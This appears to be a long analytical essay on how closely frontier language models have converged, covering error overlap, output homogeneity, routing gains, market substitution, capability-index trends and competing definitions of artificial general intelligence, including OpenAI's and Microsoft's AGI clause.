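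Claude and Gemini looked quite different in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored how far models' responses deviated over 62 tasks. The two performed best, but their deviations had a correlation of only 0.12, while the models in a lower-scoring group averaged 0.90 with each other. With only 62 tasks, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.36, but even 0.36 is far below the pair's 0.74 on the forecasting questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that every measure of similarity depends on which models and questions researchers include. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from the difficulty of the questions, and researchers can only estimate difficulty from those same models and questions.

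### Gains from combining models

If models make different mistakes, combining them should improve results. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the most that could be gained by choosing among 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Choosing the ideal model for each question would raise this to 88.8%. All eleven researchers list an affiliation with Martian, which sells technology for routing requests between models, so they have a commercial interest in a large gain.

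Fowler and colleagues corrected that figure for luck, which would have inflated it. They ran each model ten times per question, and a chooser that picks whichever model did best in those runs will often pick one that was merely lucky. Without the correction, the ideal score would have been 89.4%.

Their headline percentages make the improvement look larger. The 54% cut in errors they report is the average of 16 separate percentages. On one test of Python programming, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% cut. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%. They also claim in the paper's subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but this figure depends on much stronger assumptions. It allows every model ten attempts, for a total of 210 answers per question, and assumes a judge that costs nothing and never makes a mistake. On a multiple-choice test with four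 options, such a judge would find the right answer among 210 random guesses practically every time.

The gains were large on some tests that no model had mastered. The score rose from 70.5% to 86.4% on medical calculations and from 35.8% to 49.1% on one coding benchmark. At least on these tests, a model with a lower score often solved problems that the best model missed. But none of the 21 models is newer than 2025 and some are small and cheap, so the results do not show how much today's three leading models would add to each other.

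A real user also has no perfect judge, so a common substitute is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried this with 15 models. The best model alone got 90.5% of the questions right, and the majority vote got 84.3%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would reach 98% by majority vote.

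At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the study overstates this result when it concludes that the models collectively know the answers. If 15 people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time. A correct answer among the 15 has little value unless it came from something other than luck and the user has a way to identify it.

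### Similar replies to open-ended requests

Many requests have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 of these from real conversations with chatbots and sent 100 to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

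The average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some replies shared wording. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and had several other phrases in common. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the replies of 25 models to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These 50 replies came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own distinct style.

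Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this well-known study lacked a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that replies to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they described this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs of replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much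 smaller than it first appeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the study's best-known example with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked each model 50 times for a metaphor about time. Across all the models, 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers online to see how often people still make it, but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

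*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares how people and 23 models reply to the same requests in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between different people's replies, 0.750 between different models' replies, and 0.857 between repeated replies from one model. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found a similar result using standard creativity tests. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) warns that similarity scores have no absolute scale, so 0.750 does not mean that two models' replies are three quarters the same. The order of the three averages still shows that someone who wants fresh ideas gets more variety from a second model than from asking the first one again, but less than from a second person.

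The lack of variety also depends partly on the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

Models that give similar replies are easier to swap for one another for some purposes. A shop that needs two sentences about phone cases can probably use any of these models. But embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. Two legal memos that cover the same points may have nearly the same embedding even if one contains an error that loses the case.

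### How easily customers switch

Economists call two products close substitutes if a small rise in the price of one leads many of its buyers to switch to the other. By that standard, models that make different errors could still be close substitutes if buyers don't care about those errors. If changing supplier is expensive, even models that give nearly identical answers could be poor substitutes.

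The broadest usage data come from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can reach many companies' models with one account. Raman and colleagues analysed its daily traffic from January 2025 to September 2026, which covers 408 models. They measured how widely usage was spread with the effective number of developers:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is developer $j$'s share of all tokens processed. The effective number is 4 if four developers have a quarter each, and 1.9 if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter grew by a factor of 2.7, and the effective number of models by a factor of 2.4.

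Fairly strong models, those within 150 Arena points of the leader, processed 70% of the tokens. That range is wide, since a model 150 points behind would lose about seven in ten votes to the leader. So not all OpenRouter users insist on the top-rated model.

The spread in usage has two opposite possible explanations. The models may be interchangeable, so that customers pick whichever is cheapest or most convenient that day, or they may have distinct strengths, so that customers use one for code and another for prose. Raman and colleagues favour specialisation, but shares of total traffic are consistent with both explanations.

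These shares also don't show that individual customers switch quickly. Usage could spread because new customers choose different models while existing customers keep using theirs. Showing clearly that customers switch would require tracking the same customers before and after a price change or a rival's release. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A company that has built one supplier's model into its accounting system may behave very differently. Some of OpenRouter's traffic also comes from software that picks the model automatically.

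Other evidence suggests that benchmark scores only weakly influence customers. OpenAI's figures on its own customers showed a weak link between benchmark gains and demand, and thezvi's author stayed with a lower-scoring model. Buyers who always used the top-scoring model would have had to switch about every seven weeks since early 2024.

### Models as a commodity

A commodity is a product, such as copper or wheat, that people buy on price because one supplier's is as good as another's. The case for treating language models as commodities requires only that several be good enough for most of what customers want, even if they are not identical. A firm that uses a model to copy dates from invoices has no reason to pay more for one that can also prove theorems. If the supplier raises its price, the firm can test a rival's model on a few hundred old invoices, then switch by changing a few lines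 in its software.

Short leads strengthen this argument. A developer with a clearly better model can charge more for it, but rivals have usually caught up within weeks, and the best open-weight models follow about four months later. Any company with suitable chips can then run those models and sell access to them. Competition between these companies should push the price of a given level of ability down towards the cost of computing.

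Fowler and colleagues' cost estimates support part of this. An ideal chooser that sent each question to a cheap model whenever one was good enough could match the accuracy of the best single model at 85% lower cost on average. Real routing software would save less, because it has to predict which model is good enough. Fowler and colleagues stand to profit from routing, but their estimate shows that cheap models already handle a large share of benchmark questions.

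The argument is weaker for difficult work, where the price of the model matters less than the chance of success. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 was 20 percentage points ahead of the next best model. If a finished project is worth $500, the better model adds $100 of expected value per attempt, so a customer would pay $10 more to run it. The comparison is Anthropic's own, so the real advantage may be smaller, but even 5 percentage points would be worth $25 per attempt.

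Developers can also differentiate themselves through the products around their models. A coding agent runs inside a harness, software that holds the customer's permissions, saved instructions and connections to other software. Another company's model may need different instructions and will fail on different tasks, so the customer has to repeat its tests before switching. For a bank or a hospital, those tests and a new contract may cost far more than the price difference between the models.

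Data may make such advantages last. A company whose agent many programmers use can see which changes they accept and which they undo. Where customers allow it, the company can train its next model on this data, which rivals lack. This would fit the persistent strengths that Raman and colleagues found on Arena, though they did not study the causes. The recent fall in specialisation suggests that any such advantage has limits.

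Low costs protect a developer even if its model is a commodity. The owner of the copper mine that is cheapest to run makes a good profit at a price that ruins the owner of the most expensive one. Similarly, a developer that designs its own chips or needs less computation per answer can make money at a price its rivals cannot afford to match.

Companies could keep their advantages in products and costs even if they all sold exactly the same model. These advantages are good reasons to doubt that the developers will become interchangeable, but the sceptic's first premise is about the models. Evidence against it has to come from differences in what the models can do, such as the gap on freelance projects or the questions that only one model in a group gets right.

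## Whether convergence means that the method is nearing its limit

Sceptics see the near-equality of the leading models as a sign that the method is close to its limit. The investor Paul Kedrosky quantified how far the field has narrowed and borrowed his reasoning from baseball.

### The vanished .400 hitter

A batting average is the share of a batter's official turns that end in a hit. Nobody in the two major leagues has averaged .400 since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked why in a 1983 essay for Vanity Fair. As Baseball Prospectus summarises his reasoning, players improved while the league-wide average stayed roughly stable, and the variation between players shrank. CFA Institute's *Alpha and the .400 Hitter* (2020) quotes Gould as writing that today's champions "cannot rise nearly so far above the vastly improved average".

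Kedrosky sees the same pattern in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in an argument the economist Brad DeLong quotes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*. In the index's early years, the top model could score almost 50 points above the mean, and it led the 90th-percentile model by 26%. That lead has since dropped to 6%. Kedrosky concludes that the market is maturing, that price will become the main difference between models, and that the leading companies' profit margins will shrink.

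That conclusion is about business. It does not follow from Gould's argument that language models are near their limit, because he took the shrinking spread as a sign that the game had improved. He did think that the best athletes are close to a limit set by the human body, but he could not have learned this from batting averages alone, because they compare batters with pitchers and stay the same if both improve equally. Baseball Prospectus cites records in running, swimming and jumping as evidence that athletes really got better. ECI scores, unlike batting averages, can rise when every model improves, so they can show whether the leader's progress is slowing.

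### What the percentages measure

The 6% figure depends on the scale Epoch AI chose for the ECI, so it doesn't measure a percentage difference in capability. Grant's Interest Rate Observer, a financial newsletter that A Simple Model quotes, misread it as showing that the leading product is "just 6% more capable" than the one at the 90th percentile. Epoch AI warns that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves. It sets zero on its statistical model's raw scores at the average difficulty of the benchmarks, then stretches and shifts the scores to fit the published scale. On the raw scale, the frontier rises by only about 0.6 units a year, and weak models score below zero, where a percentage premium makes no sense.

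As with Arena ratings, moving the scale's zero changes the percentage gaps but not the gaps in points. Suppose the early leader had 126 points and the 90th-percentile model had 100, and that the models in those positions now have 162 and 153. These invented scores reproduce Kedrosky's percentages, and the gap falls from 26 points to 9.

| Change to every score | Early premium | Recent premium |
|---|---|---|
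| None | 26% | 6% |
| Subtract 50 | 52% | 9% |
| Subtract 90 | 260% | 14% |
| Add 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The premium falls in every row, so the change affects the size of Kedrosky's finding but not its direction. Part of the fall comes from dividing the gap by a higher score. If the gap had stayed at 10 points while the 90th-percentile model's score rose from 100 to 153, the premium would still have dropped from 10% to 6.5%.

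Epoch AI's table of models, which runs to August 2026, shows that the gap between the best model and the 90th percentile has narrowed. Among models released in 2023, the gap was about 8 points. It was 10 points for 2024, 5 for 2025 and 4 for the first seven and a half months of 2026, though the last figure is a little too small because it covers a shorter period. But the premium in 2023 was only about 7% on the published scale, so Kedrosky's 26% must depend on a different choice of early models, probably including some from before 2023.

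These percentiles also count models, not companies. The eight highest-scoring models of 2026 in the table all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the leader's advantage over the 90th percentile is mostly a comparison between these two companies' models. Comparing only each company's best model gives a more mixed result. Between mid-August 2025 and mid-August 2026, the leader's advantage over the second company fell from 3.1 points to 0.8, and its advantage over the eighth fell from 14.7 to 7.3. Its advantage over the third rose from 4.2 to 5.2, and over the fifth from 5.6 to 6.1, but these increases are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The weaker companies gained considerably on the leader, while those in the middle stayed about as far behind.

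### Followers and a moving leader

A gap can shrink because the leader slows down or because the followers speed up. In the following example, a follower starts 20 points behind. Each year it gains as many points as the leader, plus half the gap at the start of that year. In one case the leader gains 14 points every year, and in the other its gains halve each year.

| Year | Gap in both cases | Steady leader | Its follower | Slowing leader | Its follower |
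|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 130 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| 1 | 10 | 144 | 134 | 144 | 134 |
| 2 | 5 | 158 | 153 | 151 | 146 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 172 | 169.5 | 154.5 | 152 |

The gaps alone do not show whether the leader would reach 186 or about 156 the year after. Finding out whether there is a ceiling requires looking at the leader's own scores.

Raman and colleagues worked out conditions under which such gaps must disappear. Their catch-up condition requires developers to improve most where they are furthest behind. To check it, one multiplies each developer's gap in each category by its next improvement there. The sum of these products must be at least a fixed fraction of the sum of the squared gaps. If a developer trails the leader by 40 points in coding and is level in writing, only its improvement in coding adds to the sum of products.

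This condition alone does not guarantee that the gaps vanish. If a follower closes half its gap in each round and gains nothing else, while the leader gains 10 points, the gap settles at 20, where both gain 10 points per round. The proof therefore also assumes that returns to investment eventually diminish almost to nothing. Because developers in the model can invest only a limited amount per round, every developer's progress fades, including the leader's.

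Diminishing returns to investment do not imply a ceiling on capability. If capability grows with the natural logarithm of total investment, tripling the total every year adds the same amount each year, about 1.1 units (ln 3). Progress continues as long as someone can pay for it, though money, chips or electricity may run out before the method reaches a limit.

On real leaderboards, a 10-point larger gap precedes about 4.8 points more improvement. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.1 points, and 10 of the 12 developers showed the pattern. Developers improved most where they themselves were weak, rather than where a rival was unusually strong. The estimate is consistent with either kind of leader, because the calculation adjusts for each developer's usual improvement in a category and for the category's general movement each quarter. These adjustments remove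 the overall speed of progress, which one would need to detect a ceiling.

### How an advance spreads

Followers can catch up with a leader that is still improving if they learn its methods faster than it finds new ones. The spread of reasoning models is an example. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and kept most details of its training secret. According to Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek and Google had reasoning models by January 2025 and Anthropic had one in February, and all three scored at least as high as o1-preview. Even without the details, knowing that an approach works helps rivals decide where to focus their effort.

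Published research speeds this up. DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model, R1, and released the weights, so later entrants did not have to rediscover the method. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design underlying today's leading LLMs, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT models.

Companies also train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Models from different companies choose the same wrong answers almost as often as models from the same company, so most of this overlap must come from something the industry shares. Shared text is a likely cause, although some wrong answers are also more plausible than others.

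Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The student model can learn from worked solutions without its developer having to find a way to produce them from scratch. DeepSeek showed that this works by releasing smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It is harder to establish how much rivals distill each other's models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, but OpenAI has an interest in making that claim. If open-weight models had learned mainly by imitating frontier models, the two groups should tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that their errors were almost unrelated, but it tested only how the models judged pairs of answers.

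Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. By July 2026 the company had a model that scored 150.2 on the ECI, about the level GPT-5 had reached eleven months earlier. Experienced staff probably helped, but the company could also draw on published research and open-weight models, so its quick progress does not show how much the staff contributed.

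In the summer of 2023, OpenAI had the best model and by far the most users. DeLong points out that it could have used what it learned from those users to extend its lead, but the lead did not grow. A plausible reason is that methods, text and people spread between companies, which would make their models converge whether or not LLMs had a limit.

### The leader's own growth

The best models have kept improving while the leading models have converged. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The record among models without reasoning training rose by only 6 points a year. The overall record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 when GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September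 2026. The record therefore rose by about 15 points a year in both periods. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted a score of 165.3 to 166.1 for September.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models, both released in November, as the top models on the ECI. The trend line gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of about 164.5 to 174. Individual tests also show large gains. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and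 Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Developers choose which results to publish, so the ECI is better evidence of the general pace of progress.

The best open-weight model had almost caught up on Arena in August 2024, but this convergence did not mean that LLMs had reached a ceiling. OpenAI released its first reasoning models the following month, and the frontier began to rise more than twice as fast as before. A sceptic could fairly reply that the older method was nearing its limit and that progress continued because of a new one. Epoch AI's study of four measures of capability partly supports this. Three of them sped up, and two straight lines, with a break around the arrival of reasoning models, fitted them best. But even if one way of training LLMs was nearing its limit, LLMs could still improve through other methods.

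Kedrosky is right that the ECI has risen in a straight line, but linear growth in the index can correspond to exponential growth in another measure. One example is the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, so the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year.

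This evidence does not rule out a later limit, because a curve that will eventually flatten can look straight for years in its middle section. The ECI also measures only what benchmarks test, and Hong found that neither of the two top models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own real work tasks. Still, if the method were close to its limit, gains among the top models should be shrinking, and the ECI shows no such slowdown so far.

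### Whether voters can still judge the answers

The models may also look alike on Arena because visitors can no longer tell which of two strong answers is better. Suppose experts would prefer one model to another 76% of the time, a gap of about 200 points. If only 12% of visitors can judge the answers and the rest vote at random, the better model will get 53% of the votes, and the gap will appear to be about 22 points. The small gap would then reflect a limit of the measure, and the models could keep improving without it showing in the votes.

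The main evidence for this possibility comes from *Response drift across frontier large language models*. Its 47 raters scored ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions against references written by experts. A deviation of 0% meant an answer was completely faithful to the reference. Claude averaged 47% and Gemini 49%, while the other eight were between 78% and 81%, too close together to separate statistically. The study notes that Arena shows no such divide and argues that voters without a reference respond to fluency and formatting.

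However, the two groups may differ in something other than quality. The raters measured closeness to one reference answer, so a correct answer with a different emphasis could score badly. Marks given at random would average 50%, so ChatGPT's 80% would mean that it did far worse than chance. Yet the model behind it, GPT-5.2, scores 153.3 on the ECI, higher than the Claude and Gemini models in the study, which score 146.9 and 151.7. The raters had also collected the chatbots' answers themselves, so they may have recognised some when marking them without names. The study did not ask anyone to vote between the same answers without a reference, which would have directly tested what voters miss.

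Arena's visitors can still tell models apart when the difference is large. The leader's rating rose by 181 points between early 2023 and March 2026, so visitors would be expected to prefer the later leader to the earlier one about 74% of the time. That does not show that they can rank the current top four, whose ratings are much closer. But the limits of human voting cannot fully explain the convergence, because scores have also moved closer together on the ECI, which uses no votes from Arena.

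## What "artificial general intelligence" is taken to mean

The sceptic's conclusion holds only if the definition of AGI excludes any system unable to learn as people do. Only some well-known definitions do. Definitions differ partly because researchers coined the term for one purpose, and companies, investors and lawyers later used it for others.

### From research label to company goal

The founders of AI research wanted to build machines with general ability. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, including learning. A few years later Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, but it could solve little beyond small logic puzzles. By the 1980s most researchers were building systems for a single job, such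 as diagnosing infections or playing chess.

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Few people noticed the phrase then. Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book of essays about broad, adaptable systems. It distinguished their work from the single-purpose programs of the day, and a small research community with its own conference adopted it.

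Legg later co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI followed in 2015, so AGI, once a minority interest, became the stated goal of rich companies. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* notes that the term's meaning has shifted since it left the technical literature. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that he and his colleagues had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but he now calls the idea "almost this blurry thing".

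### Breadth, level and learning

Some of the confusion about what AGI means comes from conflating breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, with level, which is how well it does them. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person could by hand, but it can't do anything else. An ordinary school leaver can cook, argue, read a map and look after a child, but does none of these brilliantly. The "general" in AGI refers to breadth, so a definition still has to specify a level.

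Performance also differs from the ability to learn. Suppose a clerk knows every procedure in an office but can never learn another. If tested today, the clerk would outperform any newcomer. But if the office replaces 5% of its procedures every year, then after ten years the clerk can do only about 60% of the work ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), while an ordinary newcomer has learned the existing procedures and kept up with the changes.

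An LLM with fixed weights resembles that clerk, except that its developer replaces it with a newly trained version every few months. The product may therefore keep up with customers' work even though no single model ever learned the new procedures. Whether that meets the definition depends on whether the definition applies to a single model or to the whole enterprise that produces models.

### Work and profit as the measure

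The most quoted definition is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two requirements. The system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing every step, but it is not required to learn.

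The wording leaves open whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, and whether physical work counts. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. If physical work counts, even a flawless system that works only through a computer might fall just short of "most". These figures are only a rough guide, because nurses and builders also do some desk work.

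Automation also changes what is economically valuable. In 1800 most American workers farmed. Modern machines, some of which steer themselves, outperform people at much of that work, but people don't call these machines AGI. When a machine does a job cheaply, the job's share of the economy usually shrinks, and people move to work that machines do badly. A system could therefore keep taking over tasks and still never outperform humans at most of the work people are paid to do at any given time.

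OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft made these ambiguities financially important. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI. The 2019 contract, which became public at the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, defined AGI in almost exactly the Charter's words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item from the trial.

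*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the later changes to the clause. In December 2024, The Information reported on a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition has little to do with intelligence, because a narrow product could meet it by selling extremely well. Competition could also prevent a system with every human ability from meeting it, by driving the system's price down to its cost.

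In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. Microsoft did not specify in the announcement what test the panel would apply.

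The amended terms of 27 April 2026 removed that incentive. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. Because the announcement is a summary, the unpublished contract could still contain a provision about AGI. But neither the licence nor the payments now appear to depend on it.

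### Levels and marks

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed replacing a single threshold for AGI with separate ratings for how wide a range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. An "Emerging" AGI does a wide range of non-physical tasks at least as well as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The scale is demanding because it compares systems with skilled adults. For translation, for example, the median is taken only among people who can translate.

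"Levels of AGI" (2023) placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level and found no Competent AGI. It named the ability to learn new tasks as a key prerequisite for generality. But it deliberately judged systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so a model that learns through its context window isn't excluded. It did not list the tasks needed to determine whether a system reaches the 50th percentile on "most" of them.

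*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) requires AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities, with categories taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which Fortune (2026) describes as the model of human cognition with the most empirical support. Each ability is worth 10 points, and AGI requires all 100.

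| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got no points for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Later models could reach a total score of 90 while still getting zero for memory storage, if they improved everywhere else. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia and warn that the total would hide how much the gap impairs it. They treat a very long context window as a workaround that disguises the lack of this ability.

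The case of Henry Molaison shows why people might disagree about whether AGI requires lasting memory. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Two years later he still scored above average on an intelligence test, and few people would say he lacked general intelligence, but he needed care for the rest of his life. There is good reason to require lasting memory if AGI means a replacement for an employee, but little reason if it means a mind that reasons across many subjects.

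### Definitions built on learning

Older academic definitions put less weight on what a system can already do. Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed dozens of accounts of intelligence and condensed them in 2007 into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also gave it a mathematical form:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

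Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward there. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth, so an agent gains most by doing well in simple environments. The agent does not know which environment it is in. To score well in many of them, it has to work out the rules from what happens when it acts, so the definition requires learning even though the formula has no term for it.

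Legg and Hutter's formula can't be used to certify that a system has general intelligence, because no program can compute K in every case and they set no score at which intelligence becomes general. It is useful for distinguishing an agent that adapts to many environments from one that someone has prepared for a few.

Pei Wang, an early member of the AGI community, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Under both definitions, a table of correct answers would have no intelligence, however many questions it covered.

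In a 2025 survey of AGI definitions, Michael Timothy Bennett also settled on adaptation, and he describes AGI as an artificial scientist. It would have to decide which questions are worth asking, plan and carry out experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already has. He identifies today's systems' need for large amounts of data and energy as the main bottleneck. Most people could not meet this standard, since few do original science. Bennett would presumably reply that science is the purest form of learning about the unfamiliar, and that children do a modest version of it whenever they find out how a new toy works.

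### The case that AGI arrived in 2023

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in the magazine Noema that AGI was already here. Earlier AI systems did the one task they were trained for. ChatGPT and its rivals could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages, and in some cases handle images as well as text. They could also take on tasks their makers had not specified, when given instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

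Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but historians still regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They thought people resisted calling language models general because they distrusted the tests, were loyal to other theories of AI, believed that human minds are special, or worried about the economic consequences.

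Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, replied the same month that claims that AGI had arrived were greatly exaggerated. In 2022 he had defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The chatbots of 2023 did not meet this definition, since they regularly invented sources and failed at long multiplication.

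The ENIAC comparison supports Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's point that the first example of a kind may be poor. It gives weaker support for counting LLMs as an example of AGI. A computer is general-purpose in an exact sense, because with enough time and storage it can carry out any computation that another computer can. No comparable result exists for language models, so testers have to discover the breadth of their abilities one task at a time. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's dispute with Marcus is mostly about the level of performance that counts as AGI. In the terms of *Levels of AGI*, they claimed that Emerging AGI had arrived, and Marcus denied that Competent AGI had.

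### What OpenAI claimed in September 2026

The dispute resumed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but does not claim that it is AGI. The term "AGI" appears there only in the name of the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" and left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He predicted that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model" (quoted at greater length in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that Brockman personally thinks "we're there" but that OpenAI isn't officially calling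 the model AGI.

Other coverage made this less clear. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributes the view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI to the company itself, and quotes the Charter's definition beside it, which makes the claim look more precise than it was. Brockman was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, saying that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier.

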